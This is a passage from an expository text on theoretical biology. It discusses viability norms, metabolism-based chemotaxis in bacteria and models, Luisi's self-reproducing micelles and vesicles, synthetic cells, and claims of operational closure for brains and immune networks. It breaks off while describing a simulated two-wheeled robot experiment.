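By their definition, a system follows the norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the normative field. They placed their metabolism in a simulated bacterium that swims in straight runs and turns at random. It tends to keep running while food increases and to turn when food decreases, although measurement errors sometimes mislead it. Of three sample cells, one swam away from the food twice and still survived. Another started further out and at first moved slightly the wrong way. It then turned towards the food and followed the norm until it died, because its catalyst ran down before it got there.

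Barandiaran and Egbert therefore distinguish an adaptive region, where a cell with given abilities can reach safety in a given environment, from a futile region, where it cannot. Di Paolo's falling animal is in the futile region, even if it does everything it can to save itself. In later work on malfunction, Barandiaran used the normative field to grade failures. A trait is subfunctional if it pushes in the right direction but too slowly, malfunctional if it fails to push in the right direction, and nonfunctional if it has no effect. In the catalyst cell at 0.8, channels that raised the supply from 0.7 to only 0.75 would be subfunctional, because the cell needs at least 0.82.

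Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo object to calling any of this normative. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that attributing norms to agents outside a social setting is deeply paradoxical, and that dispositions (tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions) better explain some living processes. The calculations are the same either way. Someone who rejects the word "norm" can read the normative field as a table of the corrections that would prevent death, without losing accuracy. They would deny that the cell ought to make those corrections, which the equations do not imply anyway.

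### Proxies for the edge

A glider's survival can depend on squares that it cannot sense, and the models of metabolism have a similar feature. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because they depend on what would happen under various conditions and no present part of the system specifies them. In the catalyst cell, nothing physical marks the value 0.5 for a sensor to detect. The value comes from comparing production with decay at a particular supply, and it changes with the supply. A cell can respond only to something that is present, such as its food, its catalyst or the rate at which either is changing, and that has to serve as a proxy for the danger.

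Each of these proxies is unreliable for the catalyst cell. With a supply of 1, a cell with a catalyst level of 4 loses catalyst at a rate of 0.66 but is safe, because its level will settle at 2. With a supply of 0.7, a cell at level 1 loses catalyst at a rate of only 0.05 but will die. A cell that reacted only to rapid losses would respond in the harmless case and not in the fatal one. The catalyst level alone is no more reliable, because 0.6 is safe at the higher supply and 1.5 is not safe at the lower one. Supply alone is also insufficient, since a cell at 0.4 will die even at the higher supply. Level and supply together would be enough here, but real cells have many more variables.

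Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell uses food (F) as its proxy and does not respond to the state of its catalyst (A). This works because more food is always good in their model, but they admit that the cell follows its norm "blindly". If a mutation left it unable to use F, it would keep swimming towards F until it died. They suggest making its behaviour depend on A instead, so that it would keep searching whenever its metabolism was doing badly, whatever the cause. Egbert, Hanczyc and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms*, extend this idea to the beginnings of life. They describe how simple entities could regulate their surroundings in response to their own health, which they call viability-based behaviour, and propose that the antecedents of life already did so.

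An internal signal arrives late, a drawback that these arguments tend to omit. When the supply to the catalyst cell drops from 1 to 0.7, a food sensor could register the change immediately. The catalyst takes about 10 time units to fall from 2 to 1, and by then half the time in which a return to full supply would save the cell has passed. An organism that needs several hours to find new food would do better with an external signal, provided that the signal tracks usable food. Which proxy is better depends on how quickly the danger develops and how often the environment or the organism's chemistry changes, so we would expect many organisms to use both. Experiments on bacteria can test this.

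### Limits set by hand

Unlike the glider's limit, the limits in all three of McShaffrey and Beer's models are numbers they chose, such as the minimum concentration of 0.1 and the bursting point of 20. The 0.2 in the catalyst example is equally arbitrary. Choosing limits this way is common, and McShaffrey and colleagues found almost no systematic method behind the limits in models of cells.

The choice of limit matters more in some models than in others. In the catalyst cell at full supply, moving the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 would delay some deaths but would not change which of the original living states survive, because the threshold at 0.5 comes from the equation. A limit of 0.8 would leave no doomed states, because every cell that counted as alive would recover. McShaffrey and Beer's first cell is much more sensitive to the limit. Its stable state has a total concentration of 18.5, so if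 they had set the bursting point at 18 instead of 20, almost every cell would have died. Their method correctly derives the consequences of a limit, but the modeller has to justify the limit from the biology.

Earlier protocell models took their viability limits from physical facts. *Chemo-ethology of an Adaptive Protocell*, by Egbert, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, simulated a protocell at the molecular level, with what its subtitle calls "sensorless sensitivity" to the conditions for its own survival. Barandiaran and Egbert later judged the limits in this and related models rather trivial, because the protocell ended either when it ran out of catalyst or when its membrane stretched too far and burst. They argue that a real organism loses viability earlier, once it decays faster than it can maintain itself.

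Their own threshold between the viable and precarious regions captures this, but they had to make other choices. The terminal region depends on an assumed limit on how fast food can increase. Death is at a catalyst concentration of exactly zero, which a dwindling catalyst approaches but never reaches, so specifying a time of death would require choosing a cut-off. The model also has no membrane, and they concede that a single self-promoting reaction may not amount to an individual.

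## Experiments with bacteria and laboratory-made vesicles

Living bacteria have the membranes and full metabolism that these models leave out, and many swim towards food. Experimenters can therefore test whether the state of a cell's metabolism affects where it swims, or whether the cell responds only to the chemicals around it.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, the cell runs in a nearly straight line. Brief clockwise turns make it tumble, and it then sets off in a roughly random direction. Receptor proteins in its membrane bind to chemicals outside, and a chain of signalling proteins compares the present concentration with the concentration a moment ago. If an attractive chemical is becoming more concentrated, the cell keeps running. Otherwise it tends to tumble. The cell therefore drifts towards the source, a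 behaviour called chemotaxis.

Metabolism built all these parts, so every movement depends on it in that sense. The dispute is over whether metabolism also influences swimming from moment to moment.

### Adler's evidence and later findings

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler argued that in *E. coli* it does not. Adler put thin glass tubes containing different chemicals into a suspension of bacteria and counted how many cells swam into each. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list the five findings behind this conclusion:

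- Some chemicals that the cells metabolised extensively did not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they could not metabolise did attract them.
- Chemicals still attracted the cells when another usable chemical was present.
- Chemicals with similar structures competed with one another as attractants, while unrelated chemicals did not, as one would expect if similar chemicals shared a receptor.
- Some mutants no longer swam towards a chemical that they could still metabolise.

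The mutant bacteria are perhaps the best evidence, because they show that using a chemical and swimming towards it are separable. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for attraction, and most researchers then concentrated on the path from the receptors to the flagella.

Later work on *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium that lives around plant roots, gave almost the opposite results, which Gladys Alexandre and Igor Zhulin summarised in 2001. The cells did not respond to chemicals that resembled an attractant but that they could not metabolise. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stopped the cells from swimming towards that chemical but not towards others, so the inhibitor had not simply poisoned them or disabled their flagella. Adding a second chemical that the cells could metabolise stopped their response to every attractant tested,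 whereas Adler's bacteria had kept responding. The chemicals that best supported growth also attracted the cells most strongly.

The behaviour of *E. coli* is more complicated than Adler had thought. Glycerol was one of the chemicals that his cells metabolised but ignored, yet in 1997 Zhulin and colleagues found that *E. coli* does swim towards it at similar concentrations. Metabolism also affects its responses to proline and succinate, and it swims towards oxygen only if it can use the oxygen. Biologists call this behaviour energy taxis, because the cells appear to respond to electron transport, a series of reactions in the membrane that releases energy from food. Energy taxis might also help explain how *E. coli* responds appropriately to about fifty attractants and repellents with only five types of receptor.

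Adler's other findings are still valid. He had shown that attraction can occur without metabolism, which doesn't imply that it always does, and *E. coli* probably has both metabolism-dependent and metabolism-independent control.

Energy taxis shows that swimming responds to electron transport, one process on which self-production depends. In the terms of the dynamical models, electron transport is a proxy for viability. This is not enough to say that self-production steers these cells. Electron transport supplies the energy for making components but does not make them, and a cell with a healthy flow of electrons could still lack the nitrogen it needs to build proteins.

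### A metabolism that controls tumbling

Even in energy taxis, the signal usually reaches the flagella through receptors and signalling proteins. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo call this metabolism-dependent chemotaxis. To find out how much a cell could do without that machinery, they modelled what they call metabolism-based chemotaxis, in which a product of metabolism acts directly on swimming.

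In one model of bacterial movement, a catalyst turns a material resource and an energy-rich resource into more of the catalyst, plus low-energy waste. The catalyst breaks down, so without enough of both resources it disappears. Each simulated bacterium normally runs in a straight line, but at every time step it may tumble, with a probability proportional to its catalyst concentration. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays almost where it is, while a hungry one wanders until it finds somewhere better. The cell does this without comparing present and past concentrations.

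Egbert and colleagues placed 100 of these bacteria in an evenly spaced grid on a square 200 units wide and changed what the square contained.

| Contents of the square | What the simulated bacteria did | Related observation in real bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| One source of both resources | Gathered around it | Usable chemicals attract |
| The same source, with a different pair of usable resources everywhere | Mostly failed to gather | Other food suppresses attraction |
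| Two sources with different resources, and later an inhibitor that blocks the use of one | Left the blocked source but stayed at the other | Blocking metabolism abolishes attraction to that chemical only |
| Resources everywhere, and later an inhibitor concentrated in one place | Moved away from the inhibitor | Some metabolic inhibitors repel |
| A source on the right that is useless without an ingredient found only on the left | Gathered at the source only after picking up the ingredient | Cells respond more strongly to a sugar they have grown on |
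| Two resources that increase in perpendicular directions, with a toxin in one area | Gathered where the combination supported metabolism | None directly |

One rule accounts for all six results. In the second experiment, for example, the alternative food kept the catalyst plentiful, so the cells tumbled on the spot and rarely reached the source. In the last, Egbert and colleagues plotted the final positions of 5,000 cells, which had not gathered where either resource was most concentrated. The cells did not need a separate sensor for the toxin, because its effect on the catalyst was enough to keep them moving.

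This is a proof of concept, as Egbert and colleagues say. It shows that a cell could produce these responses without receptors, and could even respond appropriately to a poison that none of its ancestors had met. A receptor could do that only if the new poison happened to bind to it. Egbert and colleagues imagine two compounds that are toxic separately but nourishing together. A metabolism-based cell would approach the mixture and avoid either compound by itself, whereas a cell that relied on receptors would need special machinery to do the same.

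The model doesn't show that any bacterium works this way. Receptors that monitored electron transport could produce the same results. Egbert and colleagues also chose the energies of the reactions by hand, partly to display the phenomena that interested them, and had yet to study how far the results depend on those values. Swimming uses none of the simulated cells' resources, so a cell whose catalyst had run out would keep going in a straight line. They also acknowledge that chemotaxis can occur even if the catalyst doesn't promote its own production. An ordinary reaction whose product caused tumbling would have reproduced much of the behaviour, so the experiments provide little evidence about self-production in particular.

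Better evidence would come from bacteria without the usual signalling system. *E. coli* cells that lack most of it can still perform a limited form of chemotaxis, although in one such experiment they contained extra CheY, the protein that normally carries the signal to the flagellar motor. Fumarate, a molecule that cells make while breaking down food, could plausibly link metabolism directly to the motor. It acts on the motor's switch and makes clockwise rotation, and so tumbling, more likely, as the catalyst does in the model. As of 2010, nobody had tested whether fumarate guides swimming cells. An experimenter could vary fumarate within its normal range in cells without receptors and see whether they gather where its level is high.

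In 2008, Richard Goldstein and Orkun Soyer simulated the evolution of signalling pathways and found that a strategy of stopping wherever conditions are good evolved more readily than climbing a gradient. They suggested that a by-product of metabolism might control tumbling without any signalling proteins. Egbert and colleagues later found that adding one reactant to their own model metabolism could change the behaviour from stopping to gradient climbing.

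### Signals from inside and outside the cell

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, asked when a cell would do better to respond to its surroundings, its metabolism or both. The model metabolism resembles the one Barandiaran and Egbert used to study norms, with a catalyst that needs food and dies out below a threshold. Egbert added an upper limit, at which the cell grows too large and bursts. Without this limit, the cell would do best by seeking as much food as possible, and there would have been little to compare.

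Each cell could raise or lower its local food concentration at a limited rate, according to one of four rules:

- **Food level.** Raise the food if it is below 1.12 and lower it if it is above.
- **Catalyst level.** Raise the food if the catalyst is below 4 and lower it if the catalyst is above.
- **Catalyst change.** Raise the food if the catalyst is decreasing and lower it if the catalyst is increasing.
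- **Switching.** Combine the rules for food level and catalyst change, with a smooth switch between them.

Egbert searched for the settings that made each rule most successful. Even with those settings, cells following each of the first three rules died from some starting states that they could have survived. Cells following the switching rule survived from more starting states than cells following any of the other three.

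Barandiaran and Egbert's equation illustrates why responding only to food fails. With food held at 1.12, the catalyst dies out if it starts below about 2.96. A cell that starts at 2.5 would die at that food level but recover with food at 1.4, where the threshold is 1.76. A rule based only on food responds the same way whether the catalyst is above or below the threshold. The rule based on catalyst level takes this difference into account, but it responds late, and by the time the catalyst reaches its target there may be enough food to carry it past the bursting point. The rule based on catalyst change reduces the food as soon as a starving cell begins to recover, so it tends to hold the catalyst near its present level, even if that level is a bad one.

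The combined rule's better performance isn't surprising, since it has six adjustable settings and the others have two each. The more useful finding is that a simple switch is enough to combine the two kinds of control.

Some bacteria seem to combine the two pathways. Besides *E. coli*, Egbert discusses *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, which has one cluster of receptors at the end of the cell and another in its interior, and which must metabolise certain sugars before they attract it. This fits the expectation that a cell would benefit from both an early signal and a reliable one. But another modelling study concluded that the two pathways of *R. sphaeroides* probably evolved separately and came together when one bacterium acquired genes from another. Their presence in one cell is therefore weak evidence that the combination evolved because it provides both kinds of signal.

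Egbert also proposed a way to find out which kind of control a species uses. In simulations of cells swimming in a gradient, the different kinds of control produced different patterns over time, and these patterns depended on how the cells had fed beforehand. An experimenter could grow bacteria on different diets, put them in the same gradient and compare how they spread.

### Self-reproducing micelles

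A bacterium already produces itself, so experiments on swimming cannot show how little chemistry self-production needs. The Italian chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, who worked at ETH Zurich, tried to find out by building simple systems. He met Varela in 1983 at a workshop in Alpbach, Austria, and they began to look for chemical reactions that would be autopoietic. They first spent much time on the structure of water, which led nowhere. Hochkoeppler, Giustini and colleagues (2026) recall in their obituary, *Pier Luigi Luisi (1938–2025)*, his remark that the most challenging ideas deserve at least a test with the left hand.

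Luisi and Varela (1989) wrote that nobody had yet synthesised a chemical system that fully met the definition of autopoiesis. They proposed a candidate, the reverse micelle, which is a tiny drop of water in an oily liquid, surrounded by a single layer of soap-like molecules. Stano (2020), in *De l’autopoïèse chimique à la biologie synthétique*, describes how Luisi's group put the idea into practice. The layer consisted of octanoate, and the water contained permanganate, a strong oxidant. The experimenters added octanol, which dissolves in the oil and partly settles in the layer, where the permanganate oxidised it into more octanoate. With more octanoate for the same amount of water, the micelles became unstable and split. By one calculation, their number could increase tenfold.

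The micelle brings together two chemicals that would otherwise stay in separate liquids, and the reaction between them enlarges its boundary. But the micelle does not make the permanganate, and each division splits the remaining permanganate until none is left. Permanganate also does not qualify for the 1974 test's exception for permanent components, because the reaction uses it up.

Luisi's group also worked with ordinary micelles, clusters of octanoate in alkaline water. They floated an oil, ethyl octanoate, on top. The micelles absorbed some of the oil, and hydroxide from the water split it into octanoate and ethanol. The experiment also worked without any micelles at the start. For several hours, octanoate accumulated slowly where the oil touched the water. Once there was enough to form micelles, they absorbed more oil and exposed it to the hydroxide, and the reaction accelerated sharply.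 Micelles made from one millilitre of such an oil would have a total surface area of about 1,000 square metres.

The reaction also runs without micelles, so they speed it up but are not an enabling condition for it in Di Paolo and Thompson's sense. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, a micelle is a constraint that helps maintain itself, but one constraint is not enough for closure. An ordinary micelle also has no watery interior that could hold a metabolism.

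Vesicles are closed double layers of fatty molecules around a drop of water, so they look much more like cells than micelles do. Oleic acid forms vesicles at a pH of about 8.5, when roughly half its molecules carry a charge. At a lower pH it forms oil droplets, and at a higher pH it forms micelles. Luisi's group supplied vesicles with oleic anhydride, which consists of two oleic acid molecules joined together. The vesicles took it into their membranes, hydroxide split it into new membrane material, and the vesicles grew and divided. Under some conditions the new vesicles were about the same size as the original ones, which remained unexplained. The early experimenters had to infer growth and division because the vesicles were too small for an ordinary microscope. Jack Szostak's group later watched both happen in giant vesicles.

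### Growth, steady state and decay

The boundary molecules in these systems did not break down, so the systems did not have to replace them. Zepik, Blöchliger and Luisi (2001), in *A Chemical Model of Homeostasis*, added a reaction that destroys the membrane. As Luisi (2015) explains in *The Minimal Autopoietic Unit*, hydroxide splits oleic anhydride into oleate, as before. Osmium tetroxide then attacks the oleate's double bond, converting the oleate into dihydroxystearic acid, which does not form vesicles. An excess of ferricyanide regenerates the osmium tetroxide.

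If *S* is the amount of oleate in the membranes, its rate of change is the rate of production minus the rate of destruction:

d*S*/d*t* = *v*(production) − *v*(destruction)

By changing the relative concentrations of the reagents, Zepik and colleagues obtained all three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Reactions | Comparison of rates |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and self-reproduction | Hydrolysis of the anhydride predominates | Production is faster |
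| Steady state | Hydrolysis and oxidation occur together | The two rates are equal |
| Decay | Oxidation predominates | Destruction is faster |

Luisi compares these outcomes to the growth, homeostasis and death of a cell. The comparison with homeostasis is the weakest, because equal rates do not guarantee that the vesicles would recover from a disturbance. They would recover, for example, if hydrolysis added a fixed 10 units of oleate per hour and oxidation destroyed 10% of the membrane per hour. The membrane would then settle at 100 units. If it lost half of them, oxidation would at first destroy only 5 units per hour while hydrolysis still added 10, so the membrane would grow back.

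Suppose that hydrolysis also depends on the amount of membrane, as it may when vesicles help to make more vesicles, and adds 10% per hour, the same rate at which membrane is destroyed. Production and destruction are then equal at any size, so a membrane that loses half its material stays at half. If production rises to 11%, the membrane doubles in about 70 hours, and if it falls to 9%, the membrane shrinks by half in about the same time. A steady state then requires the experimenter to mix the reagents in exactly the right proportions. An experimenter could test which description fits by removing some oleate during a run and checking whether the amount returns to its earlier level. Even a vesicle that recovered would be robust rather than adaptive, since nothing in it would regulate the reactions in response to the danger.

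Luisi also considers the vesicles' lack of internal metabolism a weakness. Production and destruction both take place at the membrane, and the water inside plays no particular part. Luisi ended the paper by challenging other chemists to build a version whose reactions run inside the vesicle. He also complained that other researchers had hardly cited the 2001 experiment and that one referee had asked why he had done it at all. Bitbol and Luisi had meanwhile concluded that such vesicles are not cognitive, whether or not they are autopoietic.

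### Fuelled vesicles and synthetic cells

Stephen Fletcher's group at the University of Oxford extended Luisi's approach to other reactions. In *Coupled Metabolic Cycles Allow Out‐of‐Equilibrium Autopoietic Vesicle Replication* (2020), Engwerda, Southworth and colleagues wanted to make vesicles that would last only as long as they received fuel. Related micelles already behaved this way, but the vesicles were too stable because their molecules broke down too slowly. The team added a catalyst that brought in a second cycle of reactions and completed the first. The vesicles then formed and persisted while continuously replacing their material. Here, as in the 2001 experiment, the chemists had to add the instability that living matter has on its own.

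Fletcher and Elias Post came closer to a system that makes its own catalyst. According to Chemistry World, they started with oily and water-soluble materials, which slowly reacted in the presence of a copper catalyst to form phospholipids, the main type of lipid in cell membranes. The phospholipids assembled into vesicles. Under certain conditions, an organic catalyst also formed in the mixture, though the experimenters still had to supply the copper.

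Other researchers have concentrated on division. *Chemically Driven Division of Protocells by Membrane Budding* (2024) describes adding a chemical fuel called EDC to vesicles with several membrane layers. The fuel converts membrane precursor into an oily anhydride, which water then breaks down into fatty acids. A large dose destroyed the parent vesicles by turning them into oil droplets, which later gave rise to smaller vesicles. With a smaller dose, 10 millimoles of fuel per litre with 65 of precursor, thin new membranes appeared on the surfaces of the vesicles after eight minutes. They grew into elongated compartments, stayed attached for more than seven minutes and then separated as daughter vesicles. Budding continued for 15 minutes. The parents survived, which makes this much more like cell division, but the experimenters chose when to add the fuel and how much to use.

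Membranes can be made of molecules other than lipids. In *Emergent Properties of Giant Vesicles Formed by a Polymerization-Induced Self-Assembly (PISA) Reaction* (2017), light drove a reaction that joined small molecules into polymers, which assembled into vesicles several thousandths of a millimetre across. The vesicles repeatedly grew and collapsed in episodes of about ten minutes, while their number increased overall. By 2026, researchers were calling vesicles of this type "phoenix" protocells and could start their formation by adjusting the oxygen dissolved in the water. The cycle runs without anyone dividing the vesicles by hand, but it stops when the supplied ingredients run out.

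The internal metabolism that Luisi asked for has been easier to model than to build. *Protocell Dynamics* (2025) simulates a vesicle containing a reaction whose products promote their own production. Dissolved products accumulate inside, the vesicle swells and the stretched membrane takes up lipids from outside. With a waste permeability of 0.015 in the model's units, the vesicle stops growing at a size where the reaction can continue. With a permeability of 0.01, it grows until the reaction collapses, because everything the reaction exchanges with the surroundings has to cross the surface, and doubling a sphere's radius halves its surface area relative to its volume. The vesicle's death therefore results from its size and internal chemistry rather than from a bursting point chosen by the modeller. The simulated vesicle makes its internal catalysts but not its lipids, which is the reverse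 of the 2001 experiment.

Situational Intelligence's *Autonomous Homeostatic Synthetic Cells via Self-Gating DNA Nanopores* (September 2026) reports on synthetic cells whose homeostasis relies on DNA pores that open and close by themselves. Because a pore can regulate what crosses a membrane even if the cell did not make it, success with such pores would bring synthetic cells nearer to adaptivity, but not necessarily to self-production.

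Stano traces a different line of research, which uses the molecules of living cells. In the 1990s, Luisi's group put an enzyme called Qβ replicase into self-reproducing vesicles, where it copied RNA while the membranes grew. Later groups put *E. coli*'s protein-making machinery into vesicles, along with genes for the proteins they wanted. By 2020 this was fairly standard, and such synthetic cells could copy DNA, make lipids or exchange signals.

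### How near they come to autopoiesis

| System | What it makes | What the experimenter supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse micelles | Octanoate for the boundary | Octanol, permanganate, water and oil |
| Ordinary micelles | Octanoate | Ethyl octanoate and alkaline water |
| Vesicles of 2001 | Oleate for the membrane | Oleic anhydride, alkaline water and the oxidants |
| Post and Fletcher's vesicles | Phospholipids and, under some conditions, an organic catalyst | Starting materials and copper catalyst |
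| Budding vesicles of 2024 | New membranes from anhydride | Precursor and fuel |
| Polymer vesicles | Polymers for the membrane | Small molecules and light |
| Vesicles with Qβ replicase | Membrane molecules and RNA | Replicase and raw materials for both |
| Vesicles that make proteins | Selected proteins | Ribosomes, other machinery, genes and raw materials |

*Recent Theoretical Approaches to Minimal Artificial Cells* (2014) reserves the term "truly autopoietic" for systems that make both their lipids and all their catalysts. None of the systems in the table does this. Most make only their boundary. Stano calls this reproduction of the shell, as opposed to reproduction of both core and shell.

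The vesicles with replicase make something in each place, and Stano describes their autopoietic features as strong but incomplete because the vesicles do not make the enzyme. Another shortcoming, which the table does not show, is that the RNA contributes nothing to the membrane. The membrane grows because the experimenters supply anhydride, and it would grow just as well if the enzyme stopped copying RNA. Counting the components that a system makes can therefore overstate how close it is to autopoiesis, which requires the production of those components to be connected in a loop.

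Szostak, David Bartel and Luisi proposed a design in 2001 that would connect them. It uses ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as catalysts. One ribozyme would copy RNA, including itself and a second ribozyme, which would make lipids. The lipids would form a membrane that would keep the two ribozymes together. Stopping any one of these processes would eventually stop the others, if the ribozymes could not work when diluted. Nobody had built such a cell by 2020.

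Self-production requires many more components when it depends on proteins. An autopoietic vesicle that uses ribosomes to make an enzyme must also make new ribosomes and the rest of the protein-making machinery. Comparisons of genomes suggest that a minimal cell in a chemically rich environment would need about 200 genes, roughly half of them for making proteins. Simple chemicals avoid this problem but tend to react unselectively and leave unwanted by-products. Partly for these reasons, many researchers have turned to synthetic cells that need not be autopoietic to be useful, such as cells that could recognise and kill tumour cells.

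Stano and Damiano (2023), in *Synthetic cell research*, note that the experimenter fixes both the contents and the environment of a synthetic cell. A synthetic cell lacks the long history of structural coupling between ancestors and their surroundings that produced a bacterium's responses, and a cell designed to behave predictably has little room to acquire one. They therefore suspect that chemical systems which can easily reorganise themselves are more promising than complex biological molecules with programmed behaviour, although they consider the question open.

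## Closure claimed for brains, immune systems, habits, societies and machines

Synthetic cells fall short of autopoiesis because they do not make enough of their own components. Operational closure does not require a system to make its own components, and theorists have claimed it for brains, immune systems, habits, societies and machines, most of which get their parts from elsewhere.

### The nervous system

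Maturana came to closure by studying vision. In the 1950s he worked with Jerome Lettvin and others on the frog's eye, and they described cells in its retina as detectors of features such as prey. In the introduction to Maturana and Varela's 1980 volume, he recalls that this description assumed that the animal perceives an objective world and then uses what it perceives to work out what to do. The assumption caused him no problems when he began to study how pigeons see shapes in 1961, but it did when he turned to colour in 1964.

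People can see the same colour when different mixtures of wavelengths reach the eye, and different colours when the mixture is the same. If a red lamp and a white lamp shine on a wall and a hand blocks the red one, only white light reaches the hand's shadow, yet the shadow looks bluish green because the wall around it is pink. Maturana, Gabriela Uribe and Samy Frenk therefore stopped trying to match the activity of retinal cells to wavelengths and matched it to the colours that an observer experienced. This meant treating the observer's report as a state of the whole nervous system, and the outside world as only a trigger. Their 1968 article showed that this approach could generate the observer's whole range of colours. Maturana thought the result fundamental, though he admitted that hardly anyone knew the article.

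The result is good evidence that colour does not copy wavelength, but weaker evidence that the world only triggers perception. A lemon reflects much bluer light at noon than under an old-fashioned light bulb. It looks yellow both times because the visual system compares the light from the lemon with the light from the things around it. Those comparisons track how much of each wavelength the lemon's skin reflects, which is a fact about the lemon. Someone who thinks vision informs us about surfaces can therefore accept everything Maturana's team found.

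Maturana and Varela later defined the nervous system as a closed network of neurons, in which a change in one neuron's activity always changes the activity of others. The path from one neuron to another can pass outside the body. When someone reaches for a cup, motor neurons contract muscles, the hand moves, the image on the retina changes, and sensory neurons pass the change back to the neurons that guide the hand. In 1979 Varela called it "irrelevant" that an observer sees things in the environment along this path, since the path still runs from neurons to neurons.

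Strictly defined, the closure of the nervous system allows for sensory input, because the definition specifies where neural activity leads, not where it comes from. A flash of lightning changes the activity of the retina, although no neuron caused the lightning. The lightning is a perturbation, and what happens next depends on the network. Varela likewise wrote in 1992 that he meant closure in the mathematical sense of recursion, and that reading it as isolation would be "nonsense".

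This reply makes the claim believable but much less controversial. Nearly everyone agrees that the brain acts on itself and that its responses depend on its wiring. People still disagree about whether outside events ever do more than trigger a response. Maturana argued in *Biology of Language* (1978) that they cannot. He reasoned that if an outside event could specify a system's state, all systems would adopt the same state after the same event, and no observer could tell them apart. Since we can tell systems apart, he concluded that no outside event specifies a system's state.

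The argument rules out only events that determine a system's state by themselves. Two radios with different speakers sound different when they receive the same broadcast, but if the station changes from music to news, both play the news. The sound depends on both the radio and the station. Maturana's example of earlier evidence for closure is similar. In the 1940s the biologist Leon Stone rotated the eyes of salamanders, and the animals moved the wrong way when food appeared. Their wiring explains why they went wrong, but the position of the food still determines which mistake they make. An animal with an inverted eye moves down for food above it and up for food below it.

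Closure is also hard to find among individual neurons with Di Paolo and Thompson's test, which looks for processes that stop when another one stops, because silencing one neuron in a large brain often stops no other process. Varela's 1992 account placed closure at a higher level, where groups of neurons produce coherent patterns of activity that link an animal's movements to what it senses. Varela did not build a model of this version, but others later tried to.

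### Immune networks

Varela also claimed closure for the immune system, mainly in work with the immunologist António Coutinho. B cells are white blood cells that make antibodies, and each family of B cells, called a clone, makes antibodies of one shape. On the usual account, a microbe binds to the clone that fits it, and the clone multiplies and releases antibodies. In 1974 Niels Jerne proposed that antibodies also bind one another, since the part that binds a microbe has a shape that another antibody can bind. The antibodies of one clone can then stimulate a second clone, which stimulates a third, and so on back to the first, without any microbe.

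Varela, John Stewart and colleagues expressed this idea in equations. The stimulation σ of a clone is the sum of the concentrations of the antibodies that bind to it, each multiplied by the strength of the binding. If clone 1 binds antibody 2 with strength 1 and antibody 3 with strength 0.5, and their concentrations are 10 and 4, then σ₁ is 10 + 2 = 12. In simplified form, the number of cells *b*₁ in the clone changes as follows:

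d*b*₁/d*t* = new cells from the bone marrow + *P*(σ₁)·*b*₁ − *k*·*b*₁

Here *k* is the death rate and *P* is the rate at which the cells multiply. *P* is high when stimulation is moderate and low when it is weak or strong. The size of each clone therefore depends on the others, and a well-connected network can keep all of them within limits.

In *Second Generation Immune Networks* (1991), Varela and Coutinho used the idea of an immune network to explain why the immune system usually doesn't attack the body. The body's own molecules are always present, so they take part in the network, which limits the responses to them. A microbe mostly activates lymphocyte clones outside the network, and these multiply freely. On this view, the immune system's main activity is to maintain the body's molecular identity, and defence is a secondary effect.

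Some experiments fitted the network theory. Mice that grow up without germs, on food that contains almost nothing for antibodies to bind, still have many active B cells. Something inside the mice must be stimulating these cells, but it could be the body's ordinary molecules rather than other antibodies. Doctors treat several autoimmune diseases with antibodies pooled from thousands of donors. Supporters of the theory suggested that the donated antibodies restore missing connections in the network, but the treatment also acts on other immune cells in ways that don't involve antibodies binding one another.

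Most immunologists later stopped using the antibody network to explain tolerance, the immune system's restraint towards the body. In 1995 Shimon Sakaguchi identified a class of cells, now called regulatory T cells, that suppress attacks on the body. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell traced an autoimmune disease in mice to a gene, *FOXP3*, that these cells were later found to need, and the three shared a Nobel Prize in 2025. Two inherited disorders come close to the interference that Di Paolo and Thompson's test requires. Children without a working copy of *FOXP3* usually develop severe autoimmune disease in infancy. Children born without B cells make almost no antibodies, but their main problem is infection. Antibodies that bind one another therefore do not seem to be an enabling condition for tolerance.

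Varela and Coutinho were right that tolerance requires active regulation throughout life, and that the early removal of dangerous cells does not fully explain it. But a system can regulate itself without being closed. Regulatory T cells survive on a growth signal that other T cells release, and they restrain those cells, which become more active when the regulatory cells are removed. This is a feedback loop, like a thermostat's. The immune system may contain a closed network, but nobody has shown one in which each process stops without the others.

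### Habits and sensorimotor autonomy

Barandiaran thinks that Maturana and Varela's account of closure conflicts with the enactive approach that grew out of it. They distinguished what a system's parts do to one another from what an observer sees by comparing the system with its surroundings, and counted structural coupling as something only the observer sees. But many enactive theorists hold that perceiving consists of moving skilfully and experiencing the sensory changes that follow. On that view, coupling with the world must be part of how the mind works and cannot exist only in an observer's description.

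He finds the same conflict within Varela's 1979 book. Varela treats the environment as irrelevant to the nervous system's operation in one passage, but in another he says the states open to the nervous system depend on its history of interactions. A defender can reconcile the two by saying that past interactions shaped the nervous system, while its present operation depends on its present structure. This works for history but not for movement, because someone turning a cup in their hands interacts with it while perceiving it.

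In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch illustrated closure with Bittorio, a ring of on and off cells that update one another. Its environment is a random scatter of on and off states that can change the state of some cells. They found a version whose later pattern depends on whether it meets an odd or an even sequence of perturbations, and they described it as bringing forth a world of its own from the random background. Barandiaran objects that Bittorio cannot move or change anything around it, and that a random environment has no regularities for it to discover. Bittorio therefore can't model perception through action, though it might model closure.

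Researchers have responded to this problem in different ways. Vernon and colleagues look inside the body and argue that perception and action depend on each other mainly because both help to keep the organism going. Ward (2026), in *Modeling non-dual awareness via constraint closure*, worries that closed networks of processes suit metabolism but make a nervous system seem too fixed, and prefers Kathryn Nave's account, in which a system continually regenerates unstable constraints. Barandiaran instead extends the closed network outwards, so that it consists of patterns of brain activity and the accompanying patterns of movement and sensation, each depending on the other.

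With Miguel Aguilera and others, he tested part of this idea on a simulated robot with two wheels and a light sensor. The robot was controlled by a single equation, which described how far out of step two oscillators were. The oscillators stood for sensory and motor areas of a brain. The robot could steer towards a light, although it did not learn. The researchers recorded everything its sensor received and played the recording to an identical robot.

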